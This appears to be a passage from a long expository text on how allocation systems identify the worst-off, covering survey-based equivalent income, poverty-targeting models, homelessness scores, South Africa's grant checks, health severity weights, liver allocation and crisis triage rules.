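Asking people directly what they would give up avoids Ta's statistical problems, but some people don't know. Burone and Decancq (2026) studied these people in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, again using the Dutch survey, this time with answers from 2,050 adults.

The survey used the same kind of step-by-step choices as the earlier example of Dev, starting at half the person's income, except that the imaginary life had perfect social relations as well as perfect health. Each choice halved the range in which the person's equivalent income could lie. The questions continued for up to ten rounds but stopped if the person answered "I don't know".

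In total, 26 percent of people answered "I don't know", most of them in the first four rounds. On average, people took longer to give this answer than to choose one of the lives, so they don't seem to have used it to finish quickly. People in worse health were more likely to give it, perhaps because perfect health was further from anything they knew. At least half of all respondents finished with a range no more than about 2 euros a month wide, but for some of those who stopped early it was wider than 2,300 euros.

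To put everyone in order, a fund has to turn each range into one number. Burone and Decancq use a weight, α, between 0 and 1:

wellbeing = (1 − α) × bottom of the range + α × top of the range

Burone and Decancq prove that only this formula satisfies four conditions. People with the same range must be equally well off. Someone whose range is at least as high at both ends can't be worse off. A range that has shrunk to a single figure must count as that figure. A rise at one end must offset a fall at the other at a fixed rate. This last condition comes close to assuming the formula, and they present it as the simplest way to make the choice visible. The proof does not determine what α should be.

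Suppose Chloe cannot say whether she would prefer perfect health on 20,000 a year to her present life on 40,000. Her equivalent income could then be anything from 0 to 40,000. Dev has answered every question, and his equivalent income is 6,000, so either of them could be worse off by this measure.

| α | Chloe | Dev | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6,000 | Chloe |
| 0.1 | 4,000 | 6,000 | Chloe |
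| 0.25 | 10,000 | 6,000 | Dev |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 6,000 | Dev |
| 1 | 40,000 | 6,000 | Dev |

Chloe has the highest income of the four applicants and is in good health. But if α is below 0.15, she counts as the worst off and gets the grant, because she hesitated over one question.

### When caution favours the undecided

Setting α to 0, which means using the bottom of everyone's range, looks like the careful choice. It follows what Fleurbaey and Schokkaert call a safety principle, which is to avoid ranking someone as better off when they may in fact be worse off. A fund that wants to protect the worst-off might adopt it without much thought.

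In the Dutch data, only 42 percent of the people in the lowest tenth when ranked by the bottom of their range remain there when ranked by the top. About 11 percent move to the highest tenth. The table describes the lowest tenth at three values of α.

| | Everyone | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income (euros) | 1,798 | 1,606 | 1,111 | 1,075 |
| Health (out of 100) | 71 | 57 | 58 | 59 |
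| Answered "I don't know" (%) | 26 | 65 | 32 | 20 |

At α = 0, nearly two-thirds of the lowest tenth had been unable to choose, and their low scores come mainly from the width of their ranges. Someone who stops at the first question scores 0 whatever their life is like. Because the lowest tenth has a fixed number of places, each undecided person who enters it displaces someone whose equivalent income is known to be low.

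The people who gain from this caution are in as poor health as the group at α = 1, but they have about 50 percent more income.

Using the top of the range can cause the opposite error. Suppose Ben has been ill for so long that he can't imagine perfect health, and so can't say how much income he would give up for it. The top of his range is his full income of 24,000, so the fund would treat him as if he were in perfect health. Burone and Decancq conclude that no value of α is neutral. Measured inequality also depends on α. The Gini coefficient of equivalent income, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 39.8 at α = 0 and 34.6 at α = 1.

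The reasons people gave for answering "I don't know" count somewhat against the cautious choice of assuming that their equivalent income is at the bottom of the range. In their earlier draft, Burone and Decancq report that 45 percent said their income was already too low to imagine lowering it further, though their incomes were not significantly lower than other people's. Someone who can't imagine a lower income seems close to preferring their present life, which would put their equivalent income in the upper half of the range. Another 23 percent said the two lives were equally good, which puts their equivalent income exactly in the middle.

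Other people reject the question itself. Burone and Decancq removed 29 respondents whose comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task or not engaged with it. One of them had asked what use it was to imagine a situation that their illness would never allow. Removing these respondents was reasonable for research, but a fund that did the same would turn away a sick applicant for objecting to the question.

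Burone and Decancq suggest giving priority to people who are among the worst off by both ends of their range. This avoids choosing α but leaves some people unranked. About 88 percent of pairs of people have the same order at every α, and asking more questions of the same kind would not settle the order of the rest. A fund could also agree on a narrower range of α, such as 0.25 to 0.5, and act on the rankings that hold throughout it.

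They also warn that people might answer strategically if a wide range earned them priority. An applicant who learned that the fund used the bottom of the range could be assigned an equivalent income of zero by answering "I don't know" to the first question.

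## Cash aid and public services allocated by algorithm

In poor countries, many governments predict how poor each household is and pay the ones they predict are poorest. They often can't find out what people earn, because so many farm for themselves or work informally and have no payslips. Agencies that hand out cash also rarely ask people what they would give up for perfect health.

### How a poverty-targeting model works

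The standard method is the proxy means test, which governments in at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). It usually works like this:

1. Interviewers visit a sample of households and work out how much each one consumes. They also record things that are easy to check, such as the type of roof and the adults' schooling.
2. Statisticians find the formula that best predicts consumption from the things that are easy to check.
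3. Officials collect only those easy facts from everyone else and apply the formula.
4. The programme pays each household whose predicted consumption is below a cut-off.

Suppose the formula starts at 1.20 dollars a day per person and adds 0.60 for an iron roof, 0.80 for a motorbike and 0.10 for each year the head of the household spent at school. Families that score below 2.00 get the money. A family with a thatched roof, no motorbike and four years of schooling scores 1.60 and qualifies. A family with an iron roof, a motorbike and two years of schooling scores 2.80 and gets nothing, even if the father bought both in better times and is now too ill to work.

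Newer models use phone records or satellite images instead of details such as the household's roof or motorbike. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* describes the usual procedure. Researchers match the records or images to a wealth survey, train a model on the matched cases, and use it to estimate wealth where there is no survey.

The measure of wellbeing is chosen in the first step, when someone decides what the interviewers will ask. If the interviewers asked how many days each family had gone without food, the statisticians could use the same data on roofs and motorbikes to predict hunger, and the programme would pay different families. Any household adjustment, such as an equivalence scale, is also chosen at this step.

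*From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) separates predicting a quantity from using that prediction to decide who gets help. On this view there is little room for moral debate about the prediction, which should be as accurate as possible. That is reasonable once the quantity has been chosen, but choosing it is a moral decision, and in practice the choice often depends on what data a survey happened to collect. According to LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* (2026), Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi studied Peru's household targeting system and concluded that such systems can change how governments define social problems and who deserves support.

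The predictions are also often wrong. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites average error rates for a basic proxy means test in nine African countries. About 37 percent of the households the test selected were not poor, and it missed about 72 percent of poor households. Machine learning can reduce these errors, but often only modestly.

An agency must also decide how to treat uncertainty about a household's income. Suppose the poverty line is 100. One household's income is certainly 95, so its shortfall is 5. Another's is equally likely to be 80 or 140. Its average is 110, above the line, but its expected shortfall is 10 because it has an even chance of being 20 short. A programme that ranks by predicted income would help the first household, and one that ranks by expected shortfall would help the second. Uncertainty about a household can therefore move it up the list,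 as with the Dutch people who answered "I don't know".

### Togo's phone-based programme

In 2020 the government of Togo launched Novissi, a programme that sent people about 10 dollars every two weeks through their phones to help them through the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes, so to extend the programme to rural areas, it used satellite images to find the 100 poorest cantons (the country's smallest administrative units) and phone records to find the poorest people within them. It had enough money for 29 percent of the people in those cantons.

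Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, trained the phone model and compared it with other ways of choosing recipients. The table shows what share of the poorest 29 percent each method would miss.

| Method | Rural programme | Simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61 | 55 |
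| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68 | 60 |
| Informal workers (the original rule) | 78 | 76 |
| Poorest occupations | 59 | 48 |
| Fewest assets | 70 | 46 |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37 |
| Random choice | 70 | 71 |

The phone model did better than the other methods the government was considering, but it still missed about half of the intended recipients. The proxy means test did best in the national simulation, but it would have needed a register that Togo didn't have.

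The two columns use different measures. The national survey recorded what households consumed. The rural survey took place by phone, which made measuring consumption impractical, so the researchers trained and judged the model using a proxy means test instead. That test explains only about 48 percent of the variation in consumption. The rural model therefore predicts an estimate of consumption, and the 53 percent doesn't show how many of the people who actually consumed least were left out.

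Most of the model's apparent success could disappear if poverty were measured differently. In the rural survey, people with the fewest assets were no more likely than anyone else to be among the poorest 29 percent by predicted consumption. An official who ranked people by assets would have chosen a very different group, although both measures are supposed to capture material poverty. The original rule looks worse than random choice partly because it was meant to help people whom the lockdown had forced to stop working, and someone can lose a great deal of income without becoming one of the poorest people in the country.

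The model also went out of date quickly. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were among the poorest was 10 to 14 percent lower, which nearly cancelled the model's advantage over choosing recipients by area.

### Hunger and illness

Both tests in Togo define the poor by consumption, observed or predicted, so they don't show whether the programme reached people who were hungry or ill. Other surveys suggest the overlap between these groups and the poor could be small. In the German data that Decancq and Neumann used, people with the lowest incomes were almost as healthy as everyone else, so even a perfect model of income would have been little help in identifying people who were ill. The overlap may be larger in a country where illness more often leads to destitution.

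*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) offers some evidence on hunger for a different kind of model, a program that scores households' need for humanitarian aid on seven ethical criteria. Nowak compares these scores with a standard index of how well households eat. Greater need correlated with a poorer diet at 0.70 to 0.80 in three surveys, but at only 0.29 in one from Libya, where Nowak had to guess everyone's income. Nowak warns that the diet index is one of the program's inputs, so some of the agreement is built in. A stronger test would train a model on consumption alone and count how many of the hungriest families it found.

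### Asking the neighbours

Another option is to let the community choose recipients. Neighbours may know that Ana is about to qualify as a dentist, or that Ben can't get to the shops, which no list of assets would show.

In 2012 Vivi Alatas and colleagues published an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages. Officials used a proxy means test in some villages, while in others residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest. The residents were somewhat worse than the test at identifying people who consumed less than two dollars a day. The researchers found no sign that local elites had taken the money for themselves. Residents seemed instead to define poverty differently, and people were more satisfied with the residents' lists.

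Nowak summarises research of this kind as a trade of accuracy for legitimacy, but the villagers were less accurate only if consumption is the right measure. If they ranked a widow as worse off than a neighbour who consumed less, because the widow had nobody to rely on, they may have been measuring something that the survey left out.

In 180 Ethiopian communities, researchers varied how much money local leaders had to distribute and how freely they could choose recipients. IFPRI's *Who gets what?* (2026) reports that leaders with more freedom reached poorer households and more of those affected by conflict, whom fixed rules were likely to miss. When budgets were cut, leaders paid most families less rather than drop many from the list. This protects people near the cut-off but leaves less for the very worst-off than strict priority would.

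Community selection may disadvantage families that have quarrelled with the village leader or have just arrived. Villages may also define need differently, so a national agency can't easily compare their lists.

### Homelessness scores

Public services with long waiting lists face the same problem. The VI-SPDAT was for years one of the most common questionnaires in American homeless services. It gives a single adult up to 17 points based on age, housing history, risks such as being attacked or often needing an ambulance, daily life and relationships, and physical and mental health. A score of eight or more usually led to a referral for permanent housing with support.

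This measure counts deprivations and weights them equally, much like Alkire and Foster's method, but its designers assigned most of the points to illness and danger and only one to money. If Ana lost her flat, she would score very little, while Ben might gain points for his health and Chloe for depression. The answers are self-reported, so someone who hides a drug problem from the interviewer will look less vulnerable.

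Some cities use algorithms that predict a person's risk of chronic homelessness instead of counting the person's current problems.

A service could also give places to the people who would benefit most, as the clinic does when it treats Dev instead of Ben. It would then tend to turn away people whose illnesses or addictions make them hard to house, unless it had a form of support that worked well for them.

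A service that forecasts these gains from past records can also get them wrong. If staff used to house the sickest people first, those people may have become homeless again more often than people who got no help, and a model that didn't adjust for how sick people were would wrongly estimate that housing does harm.

Cash programmes involve the same choice. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026), a study of China's minimum-income scheme, Dibao, notes that the poorest households often have the most urgent need but may not be the most likely to escape poverty soon. A programme designed to move as many households as possible off its rolls may therefore pass over the poorest.

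### Ranking need per dollar

AllotNet gives a detailed example of a system that ranks people by gain and also takes cost into account. Nowak ran it on 400,000 invented households with an invented budget of $12 million. The program scores each household's need, predicts how much of that need each of up to 81 aid plans would remove, and funds the plans with the largest predicted reduction per dollar.

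The plans reached 109,650 households, but only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores. Half of the households that got help ranked below 105,556th in need. The next table shows three cases.

| Rank by need | Share of basic needs unmet | Monthly cost of basic needs (dollars) | Cost of plan (dollars) | Need removed (program's units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 82% | 78.50 | 125.01 | 0.343 |
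| 281st | 97% | 271.97 | no plan | none |
| 221,544th | 6% | 106.13 | 40.12 | 0.370 |

The household in the last row needed almost nothing, so a small payment closed its gap completely. By the program's measure, this payment did slightly more good than the plan for the fourth-neediest household, and it cost a third as much.

Large families did worst. Among the 1,000 neediest households, basic needs typically cost 1.55 times as much for those without a plan as for those that got one. The program's formula puts basic needs at about 68 dollars a month for two adults and 223 dollars for eight. Closing the same share of the gap therefore costs about 3.25 times as much for the larger household, but it earns the same credit because the program counts households, not people. If the program counted each person, helping the larger household would earn four times the credit, and therefore more credit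 per dollar.

Nowak says none of this is a fault in the program, which follows its objective. The result is defensible if the goal is to remove as much need as possible, as the program measures it, but not if the goal is to help the worst-off first, even though the program starts by ranking households by need. A later version can limit plans to the neediest 15 or 30 percent, which restores some priority for the worst-off.

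The households and their responses to aid are invented, and the weights on the seven criteria come from simulated judgements, so the figure of 384 is not an estimate for any real programme. But any system that divides benefit by cost will tend to pass over people who are expensive to help. AllotNet cannot reject anyone, and a person reviews its list, but a household at the end of a long queue may still never get help.

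### Gaps between groups

Strict priority can also widen gaps between groups that nobody meant to treat differently. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two simple systems. In a strict ranking, everyone in the first category gets a place before anyone in the second. In a weighted system, each category gets a fixed share of the places.

One example uses shelter data from a large North American city. A strict ranking puts families ahead of single adults and ignores whether people are refugees, but refugees in the shelters are more likely to be in families. If only 5 percent of people in the shelters can get permanent housing, refugees have a 5.5 percent chance and everyone else has a 4.4 percent chance. The difference is about one percentage point, but it makes refugees 26 percent more likely to get housing. If 70 percent of places are reserved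 for families and 30 percent for single adults, refugees are 13 percent more likely to get housing.

The relative gap is largest when places are scarce. Until every family has a place, a group's chances depend only on how many of its members are in families. As more places open up, single adults begin to get them too, and the gap shrinks.

Moon and Guha argue that officials look at the small absolute difference, while people waiting for housing feel the relative one. That is plausible, but they didn't ask people in shelters. The gap may also be fair. If families are worse off, giving them priority will help groups with more families, and the weighted system narrows the gap by housing some single adults before worse-off families. The gap is harder to justify if officials put families first only because families are easy to identify.

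### South Africa's bank checks

In South Africa, a dispute over a measure of wellbeing has reached the courts. The Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand (about 23 dollars) a month to adults under 60 who have too little to live on. The income limit is 624 rand a month. People apply online, and an automated system checks their bank accounts and several government databases.

In practice, the system measured how much money entered a person's account that month. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley points out in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that a deposit might be a loan or money held for someone else. A man with no earnings who borrowed 700 rand for food would be over the limit.

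Two campaign groups took the government to court to have "income" defined as regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" as regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. Under that definition, someone who lives on gifts from a cousin would still qualify, because the cousin could stop at any time. The government counts what a person received this month, even if they can't rely on receiving it again.

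In January 2025 Judge Twala (2025) ruled for the campaigners in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*. The court accepted that the state may check who is entitled to public money, but not that it may design checks so that fewer eligible people get the grant. It struck down the rules behind the automated bank and database checks and the online-only applications, and ruled that one-off payments and gifts should not count as income.

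It is less clear how many people the system wrongly rejected. The campaigners cited a 2021 estimate that 35 percent of eligible applicants, or about 4.5 million people, were turned away. Researchers had inferred this from how often people changed jobs and from the age of the government's employment records, which were one to two years old. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new rules took effect in April 2022, but those rules also lowered the income limit, so the automated checks can't explain the whole drop. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that, at the appeal, the campaigners cited a database error rate of 33 percent and said that 99 percent of applicants' appeals failed.

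The government's main defence is the number of people involved. According to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, its lawyers told the appeal judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that having staff assess them would cause "administrative paralysis". They admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said those people could appeal. But in the earlier case, the government had conceded that the appeals process was too narrow because applicants couldn't submit new evidence.

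The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people receive the SRD grant. The government has extended it to March 2028 and has delayed its plan for a permanent replacement until the court rules.

### Missing households and changed behaviour

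Better predictions don't help people who are missing from the data. Pritadrajati (2026), in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?*, notes that about 15 percent of people in Togo live in households without a phone, so the phone-based programme could easily miss them however accurate its model. Similarly, someone who sells food from home may have almost none of the wage and tax records that a salaried worker has. If the people with the fewest records are also the poorest, a model can become more accurate on average and still miss the same people every year.

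The choice of data can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In Bangladesh, a machine-learning model based on phone records found 32 percent of the poorest households, while one based on a household survey found 52 percent. The phone model was cheaper, so it could still be the better choice for a very large programme if the savings went to recipients.

Missing data can also distort the other measures of wellbeing. People in great distress may not answer a survey about life satisfaction. People who have never seen a doctor have no diagnosis for a health measure to count, and a system that uses medical spending as a proxy for illness can also miss them.

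People may also change their behaviour once they know or guess what a programme counts. In the earlier formula, the family with the thatched roof scores 1.60. An iron roof would raise its score to 2.20, above the cut-off of 2.00, so the family has a reason to put up with a leaking roof. If many families do this, a thatched roof will become a less reliable sign of poverty, and the programme will have made some of their lives worse. Other families may hide the motorbike when the official visits.

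Pritadrajati found signs of such a response in Indonesia, where the government chose households for cash aid partly by employment status. In the year after the later rounds of payments, formal employment among recipients fell by about 8 percent, mainly because fewer people moved into formal jobs. The effect was short-lived, and total employment fell by only about 2 percent. Pritadrajati thinks people probably feared that a formal job would cost them future payments. Formal employment also fell in Uruguay, where eligibility depended directly on registered earnings.

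A complicated model might reduce this problem, because people can't easily adjust to a formula they don't understand. But it could make the problem worse if people avoid any visible improvement in their lives in case it counts against them. Little research has tested which happens. Keeping the formula secret would also make it harder for a rejected family to show that the agency had made a mistake.

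## Medical care and physical risk

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as a dedicated nurse, to patients with complicated illnesses. In the 2010s, many of these systems used a commercial algorithm to choose the patients. It predicted how much each person's care would cost, on the assumption that the sickest patients cost the most.

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with patients' medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients because Black patients had less access to care.

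Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those whose scores qualified them for extra help. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the share would rise to 46.5 percent if the programme replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. Retraining the model made a smaller difference. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top-scoring 3 percent under a model trained to predict costs, and 26.7 percent under one trained to count active chronic illnesses.

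The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that prohibits discrimination through such tools and requires health providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce the risk. *Healthcare Resource Allocation, Machine Learning, and Distributive Justice* (Webb, 2025) treats the choice of what a medical model predicts, and of its inputs and training data, as a question of distributive justice.

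Developers who predict illness instead of cost still have to decide what counts as being very ill. If their model counts chronic conditions, Ana, who has mild asthma, hay fever and slightly high blood pressure, could be ranked as more ill than Ben, who has one illness that keeps him at home.

### Four measures of being worst off in health

Health economists usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health is one QALY, and a year at half of full health is 0.5. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect 45 more healthy years without a disease and 30 with it, while an 80-year-old can expect 6 without it and half a year with it. Suppose also that both have been healthy until now, and that the disease has already affected the older patient more.

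| Measure | 30-year-old | 80-year-old | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health today (out of 100) | 70 | 30 | 80-year-old |
| Healthy years lost | 15 | 5.5 | 30-year-old |
| Share of remaining healthy years lost | 33% | 92% | 80-year-old |
| Healthy years over a whole life | 60 | 80.5 | 30-year-old |

Economists call the number of healthy years lost the absolute shortfall, and the share of remaining healthy years lost the proportional shortfall. Absolute shortfall tends to favour the young because they have more years to lose. An 80-year-old with 6 healthy years left can't lose more than 6, however severe the disease. Proportional shortfall avoids this, but it implies that a 30-year-old who loses 41 of 45 remaining years is only as badly off as an 80-year-old who loses the same share of 6, which many people would reject.

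Neither kind of shortfall reflects the past. If two 40-year-olds have the same prospects but one has been seriously ill since birth, both measures rank them equally. A whole-life measure gives priority to the one who has been ill, as Nagel's and Rawls's view of priority would suggest. It also gives the 80-year-old a weak claim, even to treatment for severe pain.

### What official bodies use

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for, uses both kinds of shortfall. *Technical Support Document 23* (Wailoo, 2024) explains the method, which in 2022 replaced the extra weight for end-of-life treatments. NICE multiplies health gains by 1.2 if patients lose between 12 and 18 QALYs or between 85 and 95 percent of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, and by 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or at least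 95 percent. If the two measures give different weights, NICE uses the higher one.

The 30-year-old gets no extra weight because NICE discounts future health by 3.5 percent a year. Without discounting, the loss of 15 years would qualify for a weight of 1.2. If the disease only shortens life, the lost years are at least three decades away and count as about 4 after discounting. Even if the disease instead took a third of the quality from each of the next 45 years, the discounted loss would be about 7.5. The older patient still loses about 91 percent of their remaining health after discounting and gets a weight of 1.2.

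The rule therefore helps only the older patient, though it appears to cover both, because it uses the same discount rate that NICE applies in ordinary cost calculations. Discounting is a common way to compare costs and benefits that arrive at different times. It is harder to defend as part of a measure of who is worst off, since being 30 now does not make losing the years from 60 to 75 a smaller loss.

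The extra weight is also modest. If a treatment would give the 80-year-old one more healthy year, NICE counts it as 1.2, so a treatment that gave the 30-year-old 1.3 more healthy years at the same cost would still rank higher. A fund that followed maximin and measured proportional shortfall would choose the older patient, however small that patient's gain.

NICE applies these weights to groups of patients, not individuals. Its calculations start from the average age at which patients would receive the treatment. If Ana were 25 and had a disease that mostly affects people in their seventies, NICE would judge its severity from the life expectancy of someone in their seventies. Wailoo warns that trial participants are often younger and fitter than ordinary patients, so a company that relied on their ages could get the average age wrong.

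The result also depends on how NICE scores the quality of each year. It uses a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and converts the answers into a score using values based on surveys of the public. People who have adapted to a disability may rate it less harshly than the public does. In August 2026 NICE adopted a new set of values, so a disease could cross a cut-off without any change in its patients' health. NICE had commissioned a study of how many decisions this would affect.

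Other countries have chosen differently, with Norway adopting absolute shortfall and the Netherlands proportional shortfall. In England, Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues consider extending NICE's weights to its advice on treating particular conditions (*From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*). A public dialogue that NICE commissioned recommended exploring factors other than lost QALYs.

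### Who should get a liver

NICE judges treatments for whole groups, but a donated liver can usually save only one person, so transplant services have to rank individuals. Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev all need a liver. The table gives invented predictions of how many days each would live over the next five years (1,826 days).

| | Days without a transplant | Days with a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
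| Ana | 1,200 | 1,750 | 550 |
| Ben | 60 | 700 | 640 |
| Dev | 300 | 1,600 | 1,300 |

Ben comes first if the service ranks people by their risk of dying without a transplant, Dev if it ranks them by predicted benefit, and Ana if it ranks them by survival afterwards. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues simulated all three kinds of ranking using British transplant records.

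In March 2018, Britain switched from allocating livers by need to allocating them by expected benefit. Until then, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre ranked its own patients by estimated need. Under the new national scheme, a program ranks most adults on the waiting list by a Transplant Benefit Score when a suitable liver becomes available. Patients who need a transplant very urgently are outside this ranking, and centres still choose who gets livers from donors whose hearts have stopped. The scheme aims to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the waiting list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*.

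Younger patients soon complained that the score disadvantaged them. Researchers tested this by applying the score's formula to the records of 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data.

| | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted days without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
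| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older and younger patients were equally ill according to the UKELD score, which estimates the severity of liver disease from blood tests. But the formula for ranking transplant candidates gave the older patients nearly twice the score, because it predicted that they would die much sooner than the younger patients without a transplant and live about as long with one. Some older patients could rank high enough for a liver although their disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for joining the list.

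The five-year limit explains part of this. Suppose a 35-year-old would live 30 years with a transplant and 2.5 without, while a 65-year-old would live 12 years with one and 0.7 without. The younger patient gains 27.5 years and the older one 11.3. If only the next five years count, the younger patient gains 2.5 years and the older one 4.3, so the older patient ranks higher. A service that aims to gain the most years of life from each liver therefore has a reason to object to the score, even if it gives no priority to the worst-off.

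The limit makes practical sense because predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. Predictions of survival without a transplant are also uncertain, because patients leave the waiting list when they get a liver, so researchers never see how long they would have lived without one.

Some evidence also supports the scheme. After it began, short-term deaths on the waiting list fell and death rates evened out across age groups. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* notes that younger patients already waited longer before 2018. But the longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list before the scheme. Since then, the yearly figure has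 varied between 6 and 12 percent. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Patient charities asked for a review, and the reviewers recommended a return to need in a different form. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the reviewers' draft report from September 2025, describes a simpler score that would include both quality of life and the risk of death, and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. Some patients describe their time on the waiting list as "years lost". The charity accepts that nobody yet has a well-tested way to measure quality of life for this purpose. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that the review was complete and would move to implementation.

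Ranking patients by need again will not automatically help younger ones. If older people with the same blood test results die three times as fast without a transplant, an accurate ranking by risk of death would still put them first. Younger patients gain if the new score ignores that difference, or if it counts years of exhaustion and interrupted careers as part of being badly off. The American liver score, MELD, is also based on blood tests and does not favour older people. Hospitals can ask for an exception when a patient's score does not reflect how urgently they need a transplant.

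*NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (The News International, 2026) reports that children in Britain had ranked behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. Doctors and families had complained that children waited five times as long as adults, and in December 2026 the transplant service announced that it would give children much higher priority. Both absolute shortfall and a whole-life measure would support that change, whether or not the children were closer to death than the adults they overtook.

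### Changing the rule in a crisis

Hospitals that normally treat the sickest patients first often plan to stop doing so in an emergency. Under New York's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic, for example, ventilators would go to the patients they were most likely to save. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) models this change mathematically by making priority for the worst-off depend on how well the whole population is doing.

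In their main example, a ventilator doubles any patient's chance of survival, from 10 to 20 percent for a weak patient and from 50 to 100 percent for a strong one. If there is one patient of each kind but only one ventilator, giving it to the strong patient produces an average chance of 55 percent, compared with 35 percent for giving it to the weak one. Under maximin, the weak patient gets the ventilator, because the lowest chance is then 20 percent instead of 10.

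A hospital that combines the two rules, maximising the average in a crisis and following maximin at other times, can reach a contradiction. Suppose a crisis means welfare below 0.4. If the hospital assumes there is a crisis, it treats the strong patient, and average survival is 0.55, which is too high for a crisis. If it assumes there is no crisis, it treats the weak patient. Under maximin, welfare is the lowest chance of survival, 0.2, which is low enough for a crisis.

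Echenique and colleagues avoid this by making the rule change gradually and requiring the result to be consistent with the rule that produced it. In the simplest version, the welfare value v must satisfy

v = (1 − v) × average survival + v × lowest survival

When v is low, the average counts for more, and when v is high, the lowest chance does. Solving the equation gives

v = average / (1 + average − lowest)

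The table applies this formula to 100 patients and 60 ventilators. "Strong first" means that weak patients get only the ventilators that strong patients don't need, and "weak first" means the reverse.

| Weak patients | Average survival, strong first | v, strong first | Average survival, weak first | v, weak first | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 0.458 | 72% | 0.474 | weak first |
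| 20 | 72% | 0.444 | 64% | 0.444 | tie |
| 30 | 68% | 0.430 | 56% | 0.412 | strong first |

With only 10 weak patients, putting them first leads to 4 more deaths on average, and they still get priority under the model. With 30 weak patients, it would lead to 12 more deaths, and the strong get priority instead. If there aren't enough ventilators for all the weak patients, the strong always get priority under the model, because some weak patient will be left with a 10 percent chance either way. Leximin would still favour the weak in that case, since it also depends on how many of them remain at the bottom.

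The model rests on a principle that Echenique and colleagues call increasing inequality aversion. If an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it must remain better when everyone's wellbeing falls by the same proportion. For example, if wellbeing levels of 10 and 4 for two people are better than 6 and 6, then 5 and 2 must be better than 3 and 3. The rationale is that inequality is tolerable when it is needed for survival, but not when it only brings greater comfort.

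Someone could just as reasonably hold the opposite, that the worst-off need the most protection when times are bad. Echenique and colleagues also work out the mathematics of that view and suggest that it may fit vaccination, where a government might protect the most vulnerable first while immunity is low and give more weight to efficiency later. The model therefore describes two consistent ways to vary priority but doesn't show which is right.

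A hospital that used the model would also have to decide whose welfare counts. If it counted only its intensive-care patients, it might be in crisis every winter. If it counted everyone in the city, most of whom are healthy, it might not be in crisis even during a pandemic. This choice could change which patients got ventilators, even though the number of ventilators and the patients' chances would be the same.

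### Driving and the risk of harm

The ventilator model applies maximin to chances of survival, not to who actually lives. Some proposals for self-driving cars do the same. In *A Rawlsian Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), the philosopher Derek Leben imagines a car that can't avoid endangering someone. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under every possible manoeuvre. It then compares the lowest chance under each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre where that chance is highest.

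Suppose that a self-driving car would expose a cyclist to a 3 percent risk of death if it braked in a straight line, and each of five pedestrians to a 2 percent risk if it swerved. Under Leben's rule, the car should swerve, because that lowers the highest risk anyone faces from 3 to 2 percent. But swerving also raises the expected number of deaths from 0.03 to 0.10. The philosopher Geoff Keeling objected in 2018 that the rule gives too much weight to the worst-off.

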